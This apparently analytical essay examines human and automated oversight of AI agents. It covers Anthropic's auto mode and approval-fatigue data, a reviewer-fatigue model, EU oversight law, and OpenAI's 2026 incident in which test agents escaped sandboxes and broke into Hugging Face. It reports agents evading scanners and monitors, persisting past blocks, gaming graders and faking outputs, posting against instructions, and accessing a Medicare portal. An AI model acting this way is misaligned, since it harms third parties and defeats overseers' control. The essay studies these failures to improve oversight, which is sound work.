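The setting probably made people perform below their best. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files or customers at risk, so they had almost no stake in the outcome. An engineer about to change her company's live database has much more to lose and knows which files matter. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and they weren't trying to finish a project of their own at the same time.

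Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the product and wants agents to run for hours without stopping. An outside group should repeat the test on developers' own projects. But even if working developers caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch 54%, still far below auto mode's 89%.

### What users do outside the test

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93%. Like doctors' high override rates, this high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. It is worrying only when considered alongside the experiment, in which most people also approved a command they should have refused.

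Users' settings are better evidence that they want the prompts to stop. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Anthropic reported that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive, but it didn't make clear whether these were shares of all users or only of those with rules. A typical example is a rule that allows any command starting with `python`. The agent can do almost anything under this rule by writing a Python program, even though the rule looks limited to one programming language.

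A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The 62% includes both reckless and sensible choices, since there is little point in approving the same test suite 40 times a day. But these permissions stay in force after the user grants them, so a user with a blanket rule never sees a later prompt that even a tired tester might refuse.

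Anthropic also looked for harm in real work, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had already flagged. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the severity of each one from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm (7 or above) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

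This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those doing risky work on live systems may have preferred manual approval because of the risk. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the safety software flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have had the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. Still, the data are some evidence against the fear that removing human approval causes a large increase in accidents.

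### Fewer and larger questions

The same users who approve 97% of commands reject 39% of plans. In plan mode, Claude Code studies the project and writes a plan before it changes any source code. The developer can approve the plan or send it back with corrections.

A developer may reject a plan with "No, keep planning" because it uses the wrong library or leaves out a feature, so a rejection usually means something different from refusing a dangerous command. The 39% figure is therefore evidence that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

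Even so, it is a good reason to ask fewer, larger questions. A developer who spends 20 minutes a day on approvals has 12 seconds for each of 100 commands, or four minutes for each of five plans. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives while the developer is thinking about the task, and concerns what the result should be, which the developer knows well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that people get the most information when approving plans and file edits and the least when approving single commands, although single commands make up most approvals in commercial products.

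The weakness of this approach is that the person approves a plan before seeing how the agent will carry it out. "Clean up the old branches" is a reasonable line in a plan, but the agent may do it by deleting colleagues' work from a shared server. In Claude Code, the first option for approving a plan normally also switches the session to auto mode, so the person decides the aim and the classifier checks the steps. This division of labor is sensible as long as the classifier correctly identifies which steps the plan authorized.

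Some developers have moved towards watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting may be a better use of an expert's time than approving each action, but it offers no protection when the expert is away.

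### A model of a reviewer who tires

Anthropic's study compared human review of every request with fully automated review. Many systems combine the two: an automated reviewer lets some actions through and refers the rest to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled how many actions the reviewer should refer.

In the model, the automated reviewer gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and refers every action above a chosen threshold. The chance that the person correctly stops a dangerous action depends on how many requests that person has already handled:

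r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the person's reliability, ℓ is the number of requests so far, and C is the person's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their attention starts to slip. Up to C, they catch every dangerous action. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until they catch only one dangerous action in five.

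A person with a capacity of 25 catches all dangerous actions at the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and the minimum of 20% at the 65th. If the automated reviewer refers all 125 actions in Turan's test set, the person reviews nearly half of them at that 20% catch rate.

A dangerous action can therefore get through if the automated reviewer allows it without asking or if a worn-out person approves it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first error and increases the second. Turan tried every threshold for three capacities.

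| Capacity C | Best share of actions to refer | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, the best share of actions to ask about is 64–72%, which lets less danger through than asking about everything. That share is still surprisingly high. With a capacity of 25, it means 80 requests, more than three times what the person can handle well. It is high because the automated reviewer was poor at judging these actions, which Turan had chosen to be difficult. Any dangerous action the reviewer allows will run, while even an exhausted person stops one in five of those they are asked about. With a better automated reviewer, the best share would probably be much lower.

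An attacker could exploit the same weakness by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. Suppose the attacker adds 50 harmless actions and the automated reviewer refers 88% of them to the person. The malicious action then arrives as the 45th request, and the person approves it 40% of the time. If the reviewer refers only 26% of harmless actions, the malicious one arrives as about the 14th request and the person stops it. The attacker then needs about 100 harmless actions to make any progress, and by about 250 the lower referral rate no longer helps. Referring fewer actions makes this small-scale form of docket flooding harder but doesn't prevent it.

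Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it. The finding that more oversight can make a system less safe follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The set of 125 actions is also small, and one person decided which were dangerous. When Turan had a language model label them in three roles (cautious, pragmatic and strict about rules), it labelled 45 actions safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one. People who disagree that much about danger will also disagree about which actions an automated reviewer should refer to a human.

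The model's least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's fresh testers caught about 17%. A reviewer who starts at that rate and gets worse will stop at most 17% of the danger they see, so at least 83% gets through at any threshold. The model is useful for choosing how often to interrupt a reviewer who is already competent and attentive.

### Human oversight in European law

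The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the current text of *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. An ordinary coding agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit could.

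These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Awareness is a modest defense, since urging watchers to pay attention helped little in Mackworth's experiments. For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm each match separately, with some exceptions for police and border control.

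Two inattentive people can still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors and judged independently, together they would catch about 25%. They could catch fewer if each relies on the other. Checking a face is a different task from reading a command, so these numbers only illustrate why the law's success depends on how good each check is.

Ben Green (2022) made a broader objection after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He found that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Worse, in his view, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. The vendor can blame the agency, and the agency can blame the official who signs off each decision, even for errors that nobody could reasonably have expected the official to catch.

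Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to review and approve that case before an agency could go ahead. Anthropic's experiment is close to the kind of evidence he had in mind. An agency that wanted to rely on permission prompts would have to explain why its staff would do much better than 13.6%.

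His proposal is better suited to a government that buys a risk-scoring tool and uses it for years than to a coding agent that changes every few weeks, because evidence about the agent could be out of date before the review is over. Keeping people in charge also has purposes besides catching errors, since someone must be able to halt a system and answer for what it did. A stop button can be worth having even if nobody watches closely enough to prevent the first mistake.

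### The case for automated review

An automated reviewer checks the 500th command as carefully as the first. Each check also takes so little effort that nobody has to decide whether it is worth doing. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do. A developer who had been approving uploads all afternoon could easily have approved that one too.

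Outside testing has strengthened the evidence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic improved the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

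A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no reviewer. The effect of a reviewer is clearer in OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automated reviewer.

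Automated reviewers can also judge a command by its recorded effects, which a person at a prompt can't do. *Shall We Approve?* describes a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and records what happens. A model then compares the effects with the user's request. If the model rejects them, the system restores the copy to its earlier state. In tests, the system blocked only 1.0% of the harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones. Running the command first removes much of the guesswork from reviewing commands like `make clean`, but restoring the copy can't undo an email or payment that has already left the machine.

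### Shared blind spots

Auto mode still allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but mistakenly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the change's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a separate test, *AmPermBench*, in which automated permission systems also missed some oversteps when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

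If the classifier misclassifies a type of command, it will probably do so for every customer on the same day, and an attacker who finds the error can exploit it everywhere until Anthropic fixes it. Human errors are less uniform, because a colleague may refuse a bad command that one distracted developer approves.

The agent and its reviewer may also make the same mistakes. Both are usually Claude models, and according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code may use the session's own model as the reviewer when the usual one is unavailable. If training has left the model with a wrong idea of what a command does, a second copy will not correct it. Withholding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer, but does not prevent errors that both would make independently. A reviewer from another company might help, though models trained on similar public text may share many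 mistakes.

A persistent agent can get past even a good reviewer. If each attempt to get around a block had an independent 11% chance of success, an agent that kept trying would get through within three attempts about 30% of the time, and within 20 attempts about 90% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and Claude usually turns to something safer after a block. But because repeated attempts can add to the risk, auto mode's limits on repeated blocks matter as much as its accuracy on a single command. Checking commands one at a time may also miss harm that builds up over weeks from actions that each look harmless.

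### Keeping people able to judge

When auto mode reaches those limits, it hands the decision to someone who may not have looked at the session for hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argued that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at supervising them. The paper drew on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to handle the rare and difficult cases that the machine can't.

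Automated review could speed up this loss, because a developer who reads only the finished code may never learn the commands that approval prompts would have shown. It is hard to say how large the effect is, since Mitchell and colleagues relied largely on studies of other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of their experience, and early research into people writing essays with AI. None of this measures how well a developer can judge an agent's commands after a year in auto mode. The effect may be small if people who approve 97% of prompts without much thought get little practice from doing so.

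They also warned of a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may unintentionally push agents towards explanations that discourage careful reading. This danger is plausible but has not yet been shown in agents.

Mitchell and colleagues answered the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argued that a search engine only gives people something to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents may be changing too fast for people's habits to keep up. Better-behaved models may eventually make close supervision unnecessary for some tasks, but that is a poor reason to let supervision lapse beforehand, since people need some way to find out whether the models have improved.

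Suggested remedies include showing related actions together for review, rotating staff between tasks, and giving approval to someone who does not gain from a quick "yes". A developer waiting for an agent to finish is both its overseer and the person who most wants it to continue. A separate reviewer addresses this conflict of interest, which a better prompt can't do. Separate reviewers cost money, so a company would probably reserve them for the most dangerous actions.

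Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with its experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system well, but a company should not assume that its staff are better than the testers. It can check by planting known errors, as airports do with images of guns. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend this, but caution that employers could misuse the scores to rank workers. A company can easily run the test safely by changing only the words on the screen, as Anthropic's vendor did.

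## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach: how long warnings went unheeded

A permission prompt makes someone look at each action, if only for a second. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents in internal security tests where nobody approved individual actions, and staff looked mainly when an alarm went off. Hundreds of the agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff connected the break-in to their own agents on July 20, ten weeks after agents began leaving messages for one another and nearly eight weeks after a team at the company noticed the messages.

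The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests to find out the most a model can do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to use the open internet or communicate with the others. About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

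### Ten weeks from the first note to the discovery

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline of the incident. The earliest events happened during training, before the ExploitGym tests.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | One left a note on a shared software service, asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody noticed |
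| Late May | They reached the internet through the same service | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | They gained administrator control of the service | On-call staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that it need not stop |
| July 4–6 | Their heavy use knocked out the service | Staff found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages |
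| July 7–8 | They regained internet access and started a new message board | OpenAI had restarted the tests |
| July 11–13 | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out; OpenAI noticed nothing |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–20 | They took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | OpenAI investigated an alert, began stopping the tests and discovered its role in the break-in |

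Hugging Face, not OpenAI, ended the break-in on July 13, when it locked out the agents that were still running. A large share of the agents had stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons that outside investigators could not establish.

### Seeing, understanding and stopping

Nobody at OpenAI saw the messages during the first two weeks, or between July 8 and July 19, when the agents did the most damage. OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, which it used on many training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents. It did not run them on these tests, according to its paper *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the agents with the fewest safeguards were also among the least monitored.

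At other times people saw the activity but did not grasp what it meant. The staff who dealt with the July outage knew that agents had taken over the service. They removed the agents' access, fixed the flaw and reported it to the software's maker. But the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board, although other staff had traced the June 27 alert to it eight days before. Nor did the leaders understand why it mattered that agents were cooperating. They treated the problem as a broken service and restarted the tests once it worked again.

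OpenAI has not explained why its on-call staff let the test continue on June 27. One possible reason is that a security test is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an alert during one is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

Someone can also understand a danger but lack the authority to stop it. There is no public evidence that this happened here, since the on-call staff apparently saw no need to stop. But OpenAI has not said what the team that noticed the activity in late May did with the information, or whether it could have halted another team's work. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

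This makes it hard to say when "OpenAI" knew. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. Some employees knew then, but the people who responded to the July outage apparently did not have the full picture. OpenAI's wording also varies. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

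### Unsolved tasks and repeated attempts

Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models. These made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

Some of the unsolved tasks probably have no solution. The AI evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), cites ExploitGym's estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be attacked in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that OpenAI's models had never solved, so either the estimate is too high or models had passed some tasks by other means.

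These agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, whereas a person would eventually complain or go home. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

Much of the agents' effort was unnecessary even for cheating. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers that the test checked for, and submitting them would have earned a perfect score. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and wrongly inferred that the grader would also check how they had found each answer. Investigators later used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the break-in during its busiest hour. By that classification, 97 were interested in information about the grader or access to it.

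The agents' efforts had no real effect on their scores, but trying again took so little effort that a mistaken hope of success was enough to keep them going. A lobbying firm that spent days on an imaginary obstacle would have had to explain the bill to its client.

As with auto mode, repeated attempts can turn a small chance of success into a large one. If each attempt to get past a barrier succeeds with probability q, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

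1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success (q = 0.001), someone who gives up after ten attempts has about a 1% chance of getting through, while an agent that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance. Making each attempt ten times less likely to succeed reduces the agent's chance to about 10%, but 10,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Investigators counted roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board, so 10,000 attempts would take only about eight per agent.

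The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that the attempts are independent, and that nobody intervenes. It overstates the danger when an agent keeps repeating a method that cannot work, and understates it when agents learn from failures. The message board made such learning easier, since an agent could start from what others had already found. Overseers can do most about the assumption that nobody intervenes, because they can step in before the number of attempts grows large.

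### Acceptable steps towards an unacceptable result

On July 20, the day its staff connected the agents to the break-in, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post describing a related problem. Employees had used a model designed to work on its own for very long periods, and it often kept trying when it ran into a restriction. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

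In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers, but a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognized it, and openly explained why in its comments to the user.

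During a security test, searching a public website, saving a note and testing whether a password works may each pass a check on single actions, but together they may be the start of a break-in. OpenAI concluded that overseers of long-running models also have to consider what outcome a sequence of actions could lead to.

People cannot do this by reading every step. Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need 49 hours, almost as long as the break-in lasted, without stopping to sleep or think about how the actions fit together. Looking for malice would not have helped much either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026).

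After the problems with its long-running model, OpenAI paused employees' access and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI built the safeguards in response to failures like these, and the model did not always repeat its behavior in the replay.

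By July 20, employees had been using the model with these safeguards for several weeks. OpenAI had therefore recognized that it needed to monitor whole sequences in its employees' work, but it had not extended that monitoring to the ExploitGym tests.

### How long a part-time reviewer takes

The detection delay depends on how often someone looks and how likely that person is to recognize the problem. Suppose that unwanted activity starts at a random time, that someone reviews the logs every T days, and that each review detects the activity with probability p. The average wait for the first review is T/2 days. On average it takes 1/p reviews to detect the activity, so there are 1/p − 1 further waits of T days each. The mean detection delay is therefore

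T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If each weekly review has a one-in-four chance of detecting the activity, detection takes 24.5 days on average. The average falls to 3.5 days if weekly reviews always detect the activity, or if reviews with the same one-in-four chance happen daily. Some delays are much longer than average. With weekly reviews at one-in-four odds, about 10% of cases are still undetected after eight reviews.

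These delays matter more when the agent is persistent. If an agent makes 100 attempts a day, each with a 0.1% chance of success, it has about a 30% chance of succeeding at least once within 3.5 days and a 91% chance within 24.5 days.

The delay formula assumes that the activity continues, stays equally visible, and has the same independent chance of detection at every review. Independence is the most doubtful of these assumptions. A reviewer who dismisses messages between agents because they don't know the messages matter will probably do the same next week, and might never detect the problem through weekly reviews. More frequent reviews help catch activity that was missed by chance, but do little to correct the reviewer's misunderstanding.

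Detection here also means recognizing that something odd is a problem. OpenAI's staff had evidence of the agents' behavior in late May, on June 27, on July 5 and on July 19, but only the July 19 evidence led to the discovery. If detection meant only noticing something odd, the delay would have been about two weeks instead of nearly ten.

### Finding out and telling others

Outsiders also have to wait for a company to tell them what it has found. On June 18, an OpenAI research model gained access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of the incident 84 days later. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

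Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws mainly on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch, dates each stage of the delay. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing old test records because of the Hugging Face incident. It then took nearly four weeks to send a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on September 11. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity, four days later, and did not ask OpenAI for more details until September 22.

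Better monitoring could have shortened the first eight weeks, but not the next four. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, and later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported the government's anger at the delay. But some of the later delay was in Canberra, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces it through officials' emails and texts.

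OpenAI told Hugging Face much faster. It found the connection on July 20, told the company that day, and announced it publicly the next day. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and contacted the FBI, so OpenAI had much less to gain by waiting until it understood everything.

Anthropic had a smaller incident in July, when its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The two months include both the time Anthropic took to find the tip and the time it took to tell the police. Without separate figures, it is unclear whether the company most needed a better monitor or a faster way to notify the people affected.

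The scandal also seems to have led companies to discover things that routine checks had missed. The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to discover the Medicare access. It also prompted Anthropic to search its own records and report three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. These discoveries resemble McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms and share their weakness of depending on outsiders to notice a problem and report it. Hugging Face had security staff who noticed the intrusion and a reason to publicize it, but many other organizations would have neither.

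### Earlier alerts and a rule for stopping

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning in all training and tests where they can use tools. The monitors look for signs of cheating, deception and attempts to get around security. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI says that if this system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

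That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors after the incident, using the kinds of behavior that occurred in it. A test on that incident is therefore weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle the next one, which may look different. No outsider has checked the claim either. Greenblatt (2026), a Redwood researcher who took part in the independent investigation, noted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were outside the investigation's scope.

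A day's warning is also less than OpenAI had. The late-May sighting came more than six weeks before the break-in, the June 27 alert two weeks before, and the discovery of the July intrusion six days before. An earlier alert helps only if someone acts on it, so the rule OpenAI adopted for severe alerts may matter more than the monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false.

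On June 27, staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to continue, but they had already confirmed that the activity was real. The rule would probably have stopped the test that day if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

A faster response could have limited the damage on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. If staff had been notified within 30 minutes, as OpenAI now aims to do, and had taken another 30 minutes to decide, they would have paused the tests at about 13:00, before the agents gained access to 956 stored secrets at about 14:43. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, these secrets included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

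The rule will interrupt a lot of harmless work if there are many false alarms. Suppose there are 40 severe alerts a month, 39 of them false, and staff can rule out three-quarters of the false ones in time. They would pause about ten harmless experiments for each dangerous one. Researchers waiting for results would have reason to press for quick dismissals or a narrower definition of "severe".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, which left those tasks in use for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. OpenAI could reduce the same risk by recording who dismissed each alert and why, and having someone outside the research team check a sample.

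Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk security tests as they ran, but for most it only reviewed a sample of records afterwards. Now, when a classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping the agent before a person investigates is sensible in a test, because a false alarm usually interrupts only one run that the company can repeat, whereas interrupting a customer's work could do more harm. OpenAI also plans to end tests automatically if staff do not answer a page.

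Automated monitoring of reasoning also depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing. The agents in July did so openly. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." If developers penalize such statements during training, models may learn to leave them out but behave the same way. For this reason, Anthropic tries not to train on its models' reasoning, but it found that it had done so by accident in some runs.

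Companies can also give agents fewer reasons to persist. OpenAI is training its models to report a broken task or stop safely, and Anthropic asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they assign it. These measures could prevent many attempts without anyone having to watch, since unsolved tasks accounted for so much of the discussion on the message board.

### When the record is too long to read

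The outside investigators also had more material than they could read. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the records averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 working years.

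The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read the records and flag a small number of passages for them. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself too much to check thoroughly.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the break-in. The investigators found errors in the analysis, which was often written from the point of view of the agent it described. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description. The investigators saw no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it. METR had found similar problems with agents' judgment during earlier work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents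 inside four major developers.

This comes close to information capture, though OpenAI does not seem to have intended it. The company gave the investigators more records when they asked and raised the limits on how quickly they could analyze them.

The records were also not completely reliable, since at least 96 of them, or about 7%, contained false outputs that agents had created while testing ways to fool the grader. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its own graders and monitors read. These two findings are hard to reconcile unless those logs differed from the records the investigators received. All the false outputs the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skillful ones would have been harder to find.

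Many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the break-in was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. But the investigators found that only three to six considered alerting a person, and none did. Some treated reporting as outside their task, others saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead. A reporting channel would be easy to add, though an agent that has joined a break-in may not use it.

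Reading a random sample of records would have been a practical way to find the message board, because so many agents used it. If 5% of the agents in a large test were on the board, a random sample of 100 records would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one from those agents. Even if a reviewer recognized the problem in only a quarter of the records that showed it, the chance of finding it would be about 72%. A sample that small would probably miss a single agent acting alone, such as the one that entered the Medicare portal.

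## Utility consumer advocates: paying someone to watch full time

At OpenAI, several people saw parts of the problem, but apparently nobody had the job of putting the parts together. Electricity regulation in American states has long had a similar gap, where a utility follows every decision about its prices while its customers mostly see only the bill. Since the 1970s, most states have responded by paying for a permanent advocate to represent customers before the regulator.

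### How a rate case works

Households can rarely choose who delivers their electricity, so a state commission sets the price. A rate case usually begins when a utility's costs have risen and it asks for more revenue, though the commission can also open one if profits look too high. The proceeding resembles a trial. The utility, the commission's staff and any other parties the commission admits submit testimony and question one another's witnesses. The commissioners then decide how much the utility may collect. In simplified form,

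R = E + r × B

where R is yearly revenue, E is operating expenses, B is the rate base (the investment on which the utility may earn a return), and r is the allowed rate of return. Commissioners have a lot of discretion over r, and especially over the return on equity, the part that goes to shareholders. They also decide how to divide R among households, businesses and factories.

A recent Florida case illustrates the work involved. Florida Power & Light filed for an increase in February 2025, and the hearing that October lasted nine days and included 52 witnesses and 862 exhibits, according to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Order No. PSC-2026-0117-FOF-EI* (2026). E&E News' *PSC unanimously approves Florida Power & Light rate hike settlement* reports that the commission let the company collect an additional $6.9 billion over four years. This added $2.50 a month to a typical household's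 bill in most of the state, according to *PSC Approves FPL Rate Schedule Increase* (2025). Thirty dollars a year would not pay for an hour of an expert witness's time, and Olson's argument explains why the households don't pool their money to hire one.

### A lawyer for the customers

Rising fuel costs in the 1970s made the imbalance a political issue. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2006) reports that by 1980 electric utilities were requesting rate increases of about $11 billion, more than ten times the 1970 figure. Commissions could refuse to let a consumer group take part, so a group might spend much of its money arguing for the right to do so. According to the National Council on Electricity Policy's guide *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*, legislatures created advocates because individual customers could not realistically join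 such complex proceedings.

Thirty-three states had passed laws creating a public advocate by 2003. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes the usual arrangement. The office is independent of the commission, which must admit it to rate cases. It receives everything the utility files, can call its own witnesses, and can appeal the decision in court. Governors appoint the head of the office in 15 states, attorneys general in seven, and others, such as legislative committees, in 11. The money comes from the state budget or a fee on utility bills, according to NCEP (2022), while nonprofit advocates may also rely on donations and membership dues.

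The right to present evidence is useful because a court may overturn a decision if commissioners don't base it on the evidence and explain it. In 2006 Commonwealth Edison, the utility serving Chicago, asked Illinois regulators for a return on equity of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, a nonprofit advocate, hired an expert who used a different valuation method to argue for a much lower figure. The regulators allowed 10.045%, slightly less than the 10.19% their own staff had recommended. They might have settled on that number anyway, but they commented on the value of the board's approach.

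The EPA also had to answer significant comments, and that duty mostly helped industry, which had the resources to submit so many. A consumer advocate can use the same kind of duty on customers' behalf.

### Do advocates lower bills?

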